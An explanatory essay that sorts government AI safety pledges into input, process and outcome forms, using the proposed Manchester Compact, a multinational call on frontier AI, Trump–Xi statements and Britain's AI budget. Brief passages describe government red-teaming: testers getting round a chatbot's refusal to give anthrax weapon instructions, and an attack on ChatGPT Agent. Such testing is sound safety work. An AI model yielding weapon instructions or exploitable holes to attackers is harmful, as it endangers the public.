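# Input, process and outcome pledges by states on AI safety

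## What a state can promise about AI safety

A state pledge on AI safety is a public promise by a government to help prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Governments have made many such promises since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The promises take three forms. An input pledge is a promise to devote resources to AI safety, such as money, staff or computing time. A process pledge is a promise that someone will carry out procedures such as testing, reporting or independent review. An outcome pledge is a promise of a particular result, such as a level of risk or a limit on what AI systems can do.

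The form of a pledge matters because a government can keep its word without reducing the danger. It can spend the money on poor research, or run a test that misses the problem. It can also promise the right result in a way that nobody can verify.

### Pledges and the models they cover

Most of these promises are not legally binding. In *Non-legally binding international agreements*, Fife (2026) presented a definition of such agreements for the drafting committee of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that studies and codifies international law. Under this definition, the agreement is in writing, its participants are states or international organisations, and it does not "as such" create rights or obligations under international law. The words "as such" allow for other legal effects, since the agreement can still have binding effects under a participant's domestic law and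 can bear on how lawyers later interpret a treaty. But a government that breaks such an agreement mainly risks its credibility.

The Commission's definition covers only agreements. A government can also pledge alone, in a budget or a speech, and much of what states have promised on AI safety takes this form. Promises by companies are separate, even when made at the same summit. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, a commentary from autumn 2024, describes both state and company pledges from the Seoul summit that May. Ten countries and the European Union committed to an international network of AI safety institutes, and sixteen technology companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy models that exceeded their own thresholds of intolerable risk.

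Most state pledges concern "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The phrase gained official standing at the Bletchley Park summit. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* reproduces the summit's wording, which defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The declaration also covered narrower systems with capabilities that could cause harm. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, and a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026, a pledge about frontier AI covers a different set of models every year without being redrafted. This suits a government that wants its promise to last, but makes it harder to compare what the same government did in two different years.

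### Why governments pledge when companies build

Private companies build nearly all of these systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which industry produced 87 and universities produced one on their own. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42. By country, 50 models came from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one from Britain. Most governments that sign declarations on frontier AI therefore have few or no frontier developers on their territory. They also see little of what the developers do. For several of the largest models, the companies no longer disclose the training code, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the dataset size or the training time.

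One reason for a state to make promises about AI safety is that it has authority over whoever operates on its soil, and other states hold it to account for how it uses that authority. International law already works this way for pollution. The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, restated in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a state must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory from causing significant damage to the environment of another state. The Court added that states have a duty to co-operate, because uncoordinated efforts by single states may achieve little. The opinion does not address AI, but its reasoning carries over easily, because a model released by a company in one country can help an attacker anywhere.

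Governments also know things that companies do not, especially about weapons and hostile states. OpenAI cites governments' expertise in national security and measurement as a reason for its voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes.

The duty-holder, meaning the body that must act for a pledge to be kept, is often not the body that made the pledge. It can be the state itself, a public agency or a company. A government that promises money is itself the duty-holder, but if it promises that developers will have their models tested, the developers are the duty-holders, and the government can keep its promise only if it can persuade or compel them. Britain has mostly relied on persuasion. In November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI among the G20 countries, and reported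 that Andy Burnham had "asked" AI companies to be transparent and had offered them independent evaluation of their models.

The agency is usually an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Brookings listed seven countries that had set one up by 2024 and noted that these institutes were not regulators. The institutes cannot order a company to hand over a model or withdraw it. Britain's version, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks, and has over 100 technical staff. Other countries have begun to copy it, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Star (2026).

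### The chain from money to harm avoided

The three forms of pledge belong to different points on one causal chain. Resources pay for procedures, procedures produce results, and results prevent harm.

Evaluators of public programmes have used a finer version of this chain for decades, chiefly to judge development aid. OECD's *Managing for sustainable development results* divides it into inputs (money, people, materials), activities (the work done with them), outputs (the resulting products and services), outcomes (short-term and medium-term effects) and impacts (the higher-level effects that follow). In a vaccination campaign, the budget for vaccine and nurses is an input, vaccinated children are an output, and fewer cases of measles are an outcome. An input pledge covers inputs, a process pledge covers activities and outputs, and an outcome pledge covers outcomes and impacts. INTRAC's *Outputs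 outcomes and impact* (2024) traces these definitions to the OECD's aid committee in 2002 and warns that agencies still do not apply them consistently. Drafters of AI pledges can expect the same problem, since one ministry's "outcome" may be another's "output".

Here is the chain with one AI example along it.

| Link | What happens in the example | Form of pledge | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
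| Resources | A government funds an institute | Input | The state |
| Procedures | The institute tests a model for help with biological weapons and tells the developer what it found | Process | The institute, with access from the company |
| Results | The developer fixes the weakness and the model stops giving usable help | Outcome | The company |
| Harm avoided | An attack that would have taken place does not | Outcome, if anyone dared promise it | No single body |

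Each of the early links has real examples. On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, partly to test new AI systems. The Star's report opens with one such test, in which four experts in a government building in London tried to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax as a weapon. The chatbot refused at first, so they turned to a custom algorithm to get round this.

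If such an attempt succeeds, the testers have found a dangerous ability that the model's safeguards fail to contain, and it is up to the developer to respond. There is some evidence that developers do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several versions of the company's system for blocking malicious requests. They found a range of weaknesses before and after release, and the company used the findings to strengthen its defences. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) summarises a similar account that OpenAI gave in September 2025. CAISI found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and showed an attack that worked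 about half the time. OpenAI fixed both holes within one business day.

Those are the companies' own accounts of work they had agreed to, and the OpenAI case concerned product security, not a weapon. The accounts do show that a test can quickly lead to a fix. They cannot show whether the fix prevented an attack, because an attack that never happens leaves no record. The fix may have stopped it, the would-be attacker may have used another company's model and failed for other reasons, or there may have been no attacker.

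Earlier steps can also fail. The institute may be unable to hire the people it has money for, or the company may refuse access or grant it too late. The fix may block one way of asking and leave many others, since a safeguard usually makes an ability harder to reach without removing it. A model can also pass every test and still be dangerous if the tests are not good enough, which is roughly the institute's own view of the field. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems.

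A state has less control over its work on frontier AI than the OECD's general account of organisations suggests. The OECD holds that an organisation has full control over its inputs, activities and outputs, and partial control over outcomes. But a government without legal powers over developers fully controls only the money it spends. It needs developers' consent even to run a test, whereas an aid agency runs its own vaccination campaign.

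### Conduct and result in international law

Lawyers draw a related distinction between obligations of conduct, which require a state to make a proper effort, and obligations of result, which require it to bring about a particular outcome. The International Court of Justice used both in its climate opinion and explained how a state breaches each. A state breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not if it uses them and still misses the goal. It breaches an obligation of result simply by failing to achieve the result.

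The UN climate convention contains obligations of both conduct and result. Its parties must co-operate in developing and spreading technologies that cut emissions, which is an obligation of conduct. They must also publish national inventories of their emissions, which is an obligation of result because compliance depends on whether the inventory exists.

The inventory shows why the legal terms do not correspond exactly to the types of pledge. To a lawyer, publishing a report is a "result", but on the causal chain it is a procedure, and it cuts no emissions by itself. Similarly, a promise to publish the test results of every frontier model would be an obligation of result if a treaty contained it, but it would still be a process pledge. A lawyer wants to know what counts as a breach, while a person judging an AI pledge also wants to know how far along the causal chain the promise reaches.

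Two of the Court's other points also apply well to AI. First, it refused to rank the two types, holding that neither is automatically more onerous and that the distinction between them is not strict. Second, it held that a state required to adopt policies to limit emissions must adopt ones capable of achieving that goal, and that adopting a policy "as a mere formality" is not enough. A process pledge on AI is prone to the same failure, since a test can take place on schedule even if it could never have found anything.

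The duty to prevent environmental harm is a duty of conduct, and what it requires depends on each state's capabilities. Rich and poor states can therefore both comply while doing very different amounts, which is fair but makes their efforts harder to compare.

### Three tests for a pledge

Three criteria are useful for drafting or judging a pledge. Verifiability is how well other states can check whether the pledge was kept, given the money and access available to them. Comparability is how well two states' pledges can be compared in size on a single scale. Closeness to risk reduction is how much keeping the pledge would itself make serious harm from AI less likely.

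A foreign government can check whether the £120 million for the institute appears in Britain's budget and, later, in its accounts. It can also convert the sum and compare it with another country's, though the money alone does not make anyone safer.

If Britain instead promised that its institute would test every new frontier model before release, keeping the promise would do more to reduce risk. Other states would find it harder to check, because the evidence is held by the institute and the developers, who have commercial and security reasons to keep much of it private. It would also be harder to compare countries, since it isn't clear whether one that tests ten models for two days each is doing more than one that tests two models for a month.

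A promise that no model on the British market will give usable help with a biological weapon comes closer still to what matters. Other states could check it only if they had access to the models and tests good enough to justify concluding that none gives such help. A promise that no attack with such a weapon will occur comes closest of all. An attack would show that the promise had failed, but years without one would prove little, since such attacks would be rare even without the promise.

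Earlier links tend to be easier to observe but less important, with exceptions in both directions. Spending can be hard to trace. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the British Budget put "another £500 million" behind testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but that single figure does not show the share for testing. Some limits on AI systems, meanwhile, may be easier to check than a test done in private. Stanford HAI notes that outsiders can estimate the computing power used to train a model even when the developer does not report it, though often only indirectly.

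Pledges do not necessarily become steadily harder to compare as they move from inputs to processes to outcomes. If two states expressed the risk they tolerate in the same unit, their promises would be easier to rank than two testing regimes, but there is no agreed way to measure that risk. A demanding test that companies cannot skip may do more good than a risk limit so loose that no model ever reaches it, even though the limit is closer to the outcome.

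Regulators of ordinary industries face the same trade-off. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compared rules that prescribe a technology, rules that prescribe a level of performance and rules that require firms to make their own plans for meeting a public goal. Using cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, it concluded that required planning can work well where firms differ greatly and where results are hard to monitor. Frontier AI closely fits the second condition, which is an argument for process pledges. The economist Thomas Schelling made a related case for promising actions over results in climate policy. But Coglianese and Lazer also found that the regulator has to step in at several stages of production and that people disagree about what "good management" is. The disagreement is greater for AI, because the experts who would have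 to define a good test do not yet know how to build one they would trust on the next generation of models.

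## How to tell which form a pledge takes

Governments don't label their promises as input, process or outcome pledges, and a single paragraph of a declaration can mix all three with sentences that promise nothing. Readers can sort them in the following five steps, which are in this order because each uses the answer to the one before.

1. Split the text into separate promises. Two promises are separate if someone could keep one and break the other.
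2. Name the duty-holder of each promise. Where the wording gives the duty to nobody, write "none named" instead of guessing.
3. Ask what fact would show a breach, and write it down as a plain statement about the world, such as "the institute published nothing before the meeting".
4. Ask whether that fact concerns resources, procedures or results. The answer gives the form: input, process or outcome.
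5. Mark as an aspiration any promise for which no such fact exists, and note what is missing. Often it is a date, a number or a name.

Identifying the fact that would show a breach takes the most care. A promise to do something needs a date, or at least an occasion, because otherwise the government can always say it has not done it yet. A single violation breaks a promise never to do something, so that kind needs no date. Some promises are so sweeping that, taken literally, they were false on the day the government made them. Their drafters must have meant to allow some failure, and nobody can show a breach until the text states how much. Vague words are less of an obstacle if they have a core meaning that everyone accepts. For example, people disagree about what "human control" of an AI system requires, but a system that nobody can switch off is plainly not under human control.

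A pledge's form depends only on what would count as breaking it, whatever words the pledge uses. A promise to "ensure" yearly funding for a laboratory is an input pledge, even though "ensure" suggests a promise of results, because the state would break it by not paying the money.

When the Prime Minister's Office announced the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026, it promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. This is easier to classify than the Compact itself because it is a single promise with one duty-holder, the institute. If the institute has published nothing when the meeting opens, Britain has broken the promise. Publishing is a procedure, so this is a process pledge.

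### The Manchester Compact

The British proposal consists of four "guardrails", on human control, disclosure, independent checks and public benefit. They contain nine separate promises.

| Clause | Duty-holder | Fact that would show a breach | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI does what we want" | None named | None: no tolerable level of failure | Aspiration |
| "we can tell when it is going wrong" | None named | None: no limit on how long a failure may go unnoticed | Aspiration |
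| We can "step in" | None named | People tried to stop a system and could not | Outcome |
| Governments and the public hear about the risks from developers "open about what they know" | Developers | A developer knew of a serious risk and kept quiet | Process |
| Developers are "quick to report incidents" | Developers | A developer had an incident and never reported it | Process |
| "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks" | Developers, who must give access | A developer turned the experts away | Process |
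| "the public can be confident AI is a force for good" | None named | None: no level of confidence | Aspiration |
| AI is "built for science and medicine" | None named | None: developers also build it for much else | Aspiration |
| AI stays "out of the hands of bad actors" | None named | None: no tolerable level of misuse | Aspiration |

The opening clause cannot be meant literally, because chatbots already do things their users don't want. The clause on bad actors can't be either. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that, on the day of the announcement, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that attackers had used AI tools against Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Either clause would become an outcome pledge if the drafters added a level of failure they would not accept. The clause on public confidence would too, since a poll can measure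 confidence, but the pledge would then be about opinion rather than safety.

The clause on incidents has a different gap, which is that it sets no deadline. A developer that never reports an incident has clearly broken the clause, but one that reports after three weeks can argue that three weeks is quick. The obvious remedy is a fixed time limit, and the same British announcement includes an example. A cyber security bill before Parliament would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours.

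Nobody has signed the Compact yet. ABC News reported that Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, wants members to sign it at a summit that November. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argued that the effort needs the support of the United States and China. But in September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. That month, Donald Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

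### The September Call

On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement that makes one request of companies, one of governments and regional organisations, and one of the members of the United Nations.

The signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21, perhaps because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed as of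 22 September, although the statement remained open to others. Five of the 20 countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) belong to the G20, where Britain will seek support for its own text.

| Clause | Duty-holder | Fact that would show a breach | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "transparent safety protocols" | Companies | A company released a model without a public protocol | Process |
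| "mandatory pre-deployment testing" | Companies | A company released a model it had not tested | Process |
| Independent evaluation, with "sufficient access" | Companies | A company released a model that no outsider had evaluated, or refused the access | Process |
| "further develop and coordinate common standards" | Governments and regional organisations | None: any small step counts, and there is no date | Aspiration |
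| "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | Governments and regional organisations | A government learned of a serious incident and told no other | Process |
| Countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation" | Governments and regional organisations | A country asked for help with an evaluation and nobody supplied it | Input |
| "build on existing international mechanisms" | UN members | None: no mechanism named | Aspiration |
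| "explore creating an international institution" | UN members | None: one conversation counts as exploring | Aspiration |

The request to companies is the most specific of the three, but none of its signatories can carry it out. It is a demand, and an odd one, because a company cannot make a test "mandatory" for itself in any useful sense. Only a lawmaker can do that, and no signatory pledged in this text to pass a law.

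The clause on scientific capacity is the only input pledge in the Call. The word "ensure" makes it easy to miss, but governments are to ensure that other countries have experts and evaluators, which are resources. The clause specifies no amount of money or staff, so a government could claim to have kept the pledge by sending one adviser abroad for a week.

The document's boldest idea is an institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. But the document uses the verb "explore", so a state that signs agrees only that UN members should consider creating a body that might do these things.

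### Statements after the Trump and Xi talks

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. What they agreed about human control depends on whose account one reads.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes its sentence on AI to Xi alone. The remarks it reports from Trump are about Taiwan and China-U.S. relations in general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

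The American account came a day later from the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he described an agreement between the two presidents on military uses. Xinhua's account contains no such agreement, so whether the two states count as having joined depends on whether one relies on Bessent's word or China's published record.

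| Clause | Duty-holder | Fact that would show a breach | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi: the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" on AI risks | Both states | None: no meeting, date or subject | Aspiration |
| Xi: they should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Both states | People tried to stop a system and could not | Outcome |
| Bessent: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | Both states' armed forces | An AI system took a military decision without a human | Process |
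| Bessent: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Both states' armed forces | An AI system launched a major operation without a human | Process |

Bessent's two sentences came from the same interview but make different pledges. If a drone picked and struck a single vehicle on its own, that would break the pledge about "any" decision but probably not the one about a "major" operation. Both are process pledges, because human involvement is a step in a procedure. An officer who approves a target list without reading it is still involved, but the strike may be as bad as if no one had looked. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

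The pledge's scope is also unclear. Bessent spoke of "SI", for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. Another government could take the term literally to mean only systems far beyond today's, and the pledge would then cover nothing that either army now uses.

An older, narrower statement on the same theme dates from November 2024, when Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. "Affirmed the need" is weak wording, but the statement concerns a single decision, so it is easy to see that a system that can order a launch by itself would breach it.

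The clearest American and Chinese pledges on AI came in September, two months before Shenzhen. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Both are process pledges, and the dialogue has a deadline. Neither does much for safety until someone uses the channel or the dialogue produces something, but each government can tell whether the other took part.

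### Promises that only companies can keep

In most procedural clauses of the Compact and the Call, the duty falls on a company, so a government that signs has promised how someone else will act. Neither text specifies whether the government has broken its pledge if a developer refuses.

Readers can classify these clauses by separating the company's act from the state's and taking each through the five steps. Letting an outside expert examine a model is the company's act, and it is a process. The state can promise to require access and punish refusal only if it has legal authority over the company. Otherwise it can promise only to ask, and it keeps that promise as soon as it asks. Britain may continue to rely on requests for some time. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government is putting an international agreement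 ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

The signatories of the Call have even less influence over the developers, since none of the four countries with the most notable models in Stanford HAI's count was an original signatory. A country without developers can still set conditions for models sold in its market, which gives real power to an economy the size of the European Union but little to Iceland.

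Sometimes the companies make the promise themselves. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the developers that signed ten principles for "responsible development" in early December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles after King Charles III had invited the parties to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. Although the headline credits the UK with securing the pledges, they were made by the companies that must carry them out, so they are not state pledges and do not belong in a list of Britain's commitments.

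A government with no power over developers can still make a pledge that it alone can keep or break. For example, it could promise that its institute will publish a quarterly list of the developers that refused access to a model. Developers could still refuse, but their refusal would not break the promise.

### Laws, thresholds and computing caps

A promise to pass a law is a process pledge, whatever the law contains. The British government has said that it "will pass" the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which contains the 24-hour rule. It would break that pledge if it dropped the bill or let it lapse. The rules inside the bill need to be classified separately, with their own duty-holders, who here are the operators of essential services, data centres and IT providers. If a bill set a maximum level of risk, that would be an outcome rule, but the promise to enact it would still be a process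 pledge. In the same announcement, the government said it will table an amendment committing it to review whether its own services should come under the new rules. It could keep that promise and still leave every government service outside them.

A pledge that sets a capability threshold refers to what AI systems can do, but it is an outcome pledge only if crossing the threshold would itself break the pledge, as when the text forbids crossing. Under the arrangement in the Call, crossing would only lead the proposed institution to convene states, and the breach would be a failure to hold the meeting. The arrangement is therefore a process pledge with a trigger clause, meaning a clause under which a measured result sets off a duty to spend, test, report, meet or stop. The duty matters far more than the threshold, because a meeting may lead to a decision to stop or only to a communiqué.

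A cap on the computing power used to train a model belongs with the outcome pledges, even though computing power is an input to training. An input pledge devotes resources to safety, whereas a cap restricts the resources that developers may use to build dangerous systems. Governments would adopt a cap to limit what AI systems can do, using computing power as a proxy because capability is hard to measure directly. The cap should be listed with a note that the limit is indirect, since developers may find ways to build a more capable model under the same cap. A government's promise of computing time to its safety institute is an input pledge, even though it may use the same unit as a cap.

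### The mix of forms in these texts

The three texts contain 21 clauses.

| Text | Input | Process | Outcome | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact proposal | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| September Call | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Statements after the Trump and Xi talks | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

Another reader might split a sentence differently and change a count by one or two. The counts cover only these texts, which are all statements by leaders, so they leave out pledges made elsewhere, such as the £500 million Britain promised in the Budget.

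Of the 21 clauses, 18 are process clauses or aspirations. Each of the nine process clauses has an identifiable party responsible for it, but in six that party is a company. Both outcome clauses concern the ability to stop an AI system, and neither includes a way to check before an emergency that the ability exists. None of the clauses contains a sum of money, a calendar date or a measured level of risk or capability. At about the same time, however, the governments set deadlines for smaller things, such as the institute's standards, due before Miami, and the American and Chinese dialogue, due by November.

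## Writing and checking a pledge of money or staff

Only one of the 21 clauses in those leaders' texts promised resources, and it gave no amount. Governments usually promise money at home, in a budget, where a finance ministry has to find the funds and a parliament can ask how they were spent. Input pledges should therefore be the easiest of the three forms to check, but checking one can still take a lot of work, as with Britain's promise of £500 million in autumn 2026.

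### Britain's £500 million

The Prime Minister's Office said the £500 million was on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years ahead. It said the money was for testing, cyber defence and protecting public services, but did not give a breakdown or say how many years the money would cover.

A reader can piece together a breakdown from HM Treasury's statement of 24 October and the items that *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported four days later, on Budget day.

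| Item | £ million | Which named purpose it serves |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing frontier AI |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will look for weaknesses in infrastructure | 70 | Cyber defence |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Cyber defence |
| National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls | 40 | Cyber defence, loosely |
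| Cyber security in hospitals, schools and councils | 24 | Protection of public services |
| Subtotal | 314 | |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | None of the three |
| Total | 479 | |

The purposes named in the announcement leave £186 million of the headline figure unaccounted for. Including biosecurity reduces the gap to £21 million, which could be rounding or a few smaller items. The headline figure probably does include biosecurity, which means that about a third of the money serves a purpose not named in the announcement. Testing gets at most £120 million, less than a quarter of the headline figure, and the institute will also use that money for research and technical standards.

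Other figures circulated at the same time. Black Country Radio's *UK pledges to spend £600m to defend against AI health and security threats* (2026) used the size of the government's whole AI package. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, lists what else was in it, including £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies, £60 million for a procurement scheme, £30 million for local partnerships, £23 million for an institute of AI economics and £18 million for a chip design academy. Those five items total £191 million, and none of them is for defence. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan One Year On* also promises "up to" £500 million to a unit that backs AI companies, and a careless search could easily turn up this second £500 million pledge instead of the right one.

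### A fixed sum or a share

A fixed sum is the simplest promise to check, because checkers only need to confirm that the government paid it. But inflation reduces its value. After ten years of 3% inflation, £100 million buys what £74 million buys today. The sum also stays the same however fast AI grows.

A pledge written as a share adjusts automatically, provided the drafter picks a sensible base. National income is the safest base for verification because statistical offices publish it under common international rules, and it also allows for a country's size. But it grows by a few per cent a year, while AI investment has grown much faster, so a government could keep its share steady even as its safety funding fell further behind AI investment.

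Public spending on AI is a closer match, because safety spending then has to keep pace with what the state spends on promoting the technology. But a government can also raise the share by cutting other AI spending. Suppose it spends 20 million on safety and 80 million on other AI work, so safety gets 20%. It can reach one third by raising safety spending to 40 million or by cutting the other work to 40 million. Public spending on AI is also hard to define. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 review gave £2 billion to the government's AI action plan, of which £240 million went to the AI Security Institute. That is 12%, but the £2 billion includes computing for researchers and investment in companies, and presumably excludes military spending on AI.

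All AI research, public and private, would be the most relevant base, but it is a poor one for a state pledge because companies do most of the research and disclose little about what it costs. A government could also breach its pledge because one developer had doubled its budget.

### The proposal to spend a third

In October 2023 a group of prominent AI scientists from China and the West called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The scientists also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". In May 2024 some of them repeated the figure in a Science article that estimated that 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

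The request to governments is less demanding than it appears. It is most naturally read as a third of a government's own AI research budget, so a state that funds almost no AI research could comply by spending almost nothing. Research on governance also counts, so a government could meet much of the request by paying political scientists and lawyers, which may be worthwhile but is different from testing models.

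No government is known to have adopted the target. If Britain's £2 billion were the right base, one third would have been about £667 million, nearly three times what the institute received. The proposal was probably more useful as a yardstick, because asking a ministry for its percentage is informative even if the ministry has no figure.

A company's promise shows how a pledge to devote a share of a resource can fail. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date" to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, over four years. The phrase "to date" fixed the base in 2023, so the team's share of the company's total computing power would have shrunk as the company grew. In May 2024, the month OpenAI dissolved the team, Fortune cited people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything near the promised amount. Outsiders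 could not have checked whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because it published neither the total nor the team's allocation.

### What counts as safety

The British package contains between £120 million and £479 million of safety money, depending on how "safety" is defined, and the government never defined it. A narrow definition counts only money for finding and fixing dangerous behaviour in AI systems themselves. That covers the institute's £120 million and arguably the £40 million for the unit that will watch for rogue agents. A wide definition adds defences against people who use AI to attack, and so includes everything in the table.

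There is a decent case for the wide version, because a hospital that has fixed a security flaw is safer whichever model an attacker uses, including models that no government can test or withdraw. But hospitals needed cyber security long before anyone worried about frontier AI, and spending that would have happened anyway is weak evidence of effort on AI.

An annex to the pledge can name each activity that counts and give a fixed percentage for mixed items, such as the National Cyber Shield, where £25 million of the £60 million is a challenge fund to support British AI and cyber security firms. A list is better than trying to count only the spending that advanced AI made necessary, because nobody can verify what a government would have done if advanced AI did not exist.

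The total should exclude gifts from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits may be very useful, but the state is not paying for them, and the companies set the prices used to value them.

### New money and old money

"Another £500 million" implies earlier funding, but sources give different figures for it. The Prime Minister's Office gives £200 million for the last Spending Review, while Civil Service World gives £240 million for the institute alone. The two figures may cover different years or activities. Computer Weekly's *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience* (2026), from January, describes money for much the same purpose as the Budget's £24 million for hospitals, schools and councils. The £24 million may be part of the £210 million or an addition to it. Another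 cyber plan is due on 9 December 2026, when ministers could announce some of the same money again.

Reorganisations make the baseline harder to follow. The 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, records that the government's cyber directorate moved there from the Cabinet Office in June 2025. The move would have increased the department's cyber budget even if national spending stayed the same. The AI Security Institute was part of DSIT at the time of the 2025 review but now belongs to the Cabinet Office, so anyone following only DSIT's accounts would see safety spending disappear from them.

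Programmes change their names too. A departmental spending estimate published by the UK Parliament lists money for "AI Exemplars (now known as AI Frontiers)". The programme is about modernising government, but a foreign official who saw only the new name could reasonably take it for work on frontier AI safety.

The same document shows how an announced sum differs from a budgeted one. Ministers had announced £42 million for the programme, but the department budgeted £40.5 million because of an adjustment under the Barnett formula, which governs how changes in spending affect the funding of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. That difference is small and innocent, but actual spending can fall further below the budget if a department cannot hire fast enough. A pledge to "spend" money is therefore more useful than a pledge to "allocate" it, which is met on Budget day, although spending can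 be checked only when the accounts close a year or more later. A good pledge requires both figures, so that other states can check the allocation while they wait for the accounts.

The number of years a pledge covers matters as much as the sum, since £500 million funds a large programme over one year but a modest one over five. A longer commitment lets an institute offer permanent jobs and order equipment. But unless the pledge sets a minimum for each year, a government can leave most of the spending to the final years, when someone else may be in office.

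### An invented example

Suppose a country promises 500 million for AI safety over five years. Someone checking the pledge finds that the government had already announced 200 million of it and that 150 million is for general cyber defence.

| Step | Amount (millions) | Remaining (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline sum | | 500 |
| Less money announced earlier | 200 | 300 |
| Less general cyber defence | 150 | 150 |
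| Divided by five years | | 30 a year |

The new safety money is 30 million a year, compared with the 100 million a year implied by the headline. The 30 million figure is right only if the two deductions don't overlap. If 50 million of the earlier money was for general cyber defence, the checker has subtracted it twice, and the correct figure is 40 million a year. Separately, if the government lets an existing testing programme worth 10 million a year lapse, the net increase falls from 30 million to 20 million a year.

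The imaginary government could have spared everyone this arithmetic with a clause like the following:

> In each financial year from 2027 to 2031, the government will spend at least 30 million more on the activities listed in the annex than the 25 million it spent on them in 2025. Both sums are in 2025 prices. The government will publish audited spending for each activity within nine months of the end of each year. It will not count contributions from companies.

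### NATO's spending targets

NATO has more than a decade of experience with a pledge of this kind. At the Wales summit in September 2014, members that spent less than 2% of national income on defence agreed to "aim to move towards" that level within ten years. They also set a guideline of spending 20% of their defence budgets on major equipment, including research. Three members met the 2% level in 2014, fewer than ten did in 2021, and more than twenty did in 2024. The timing suggests that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did more than the pledge to raise spending, although the pledge gave governments a common target.

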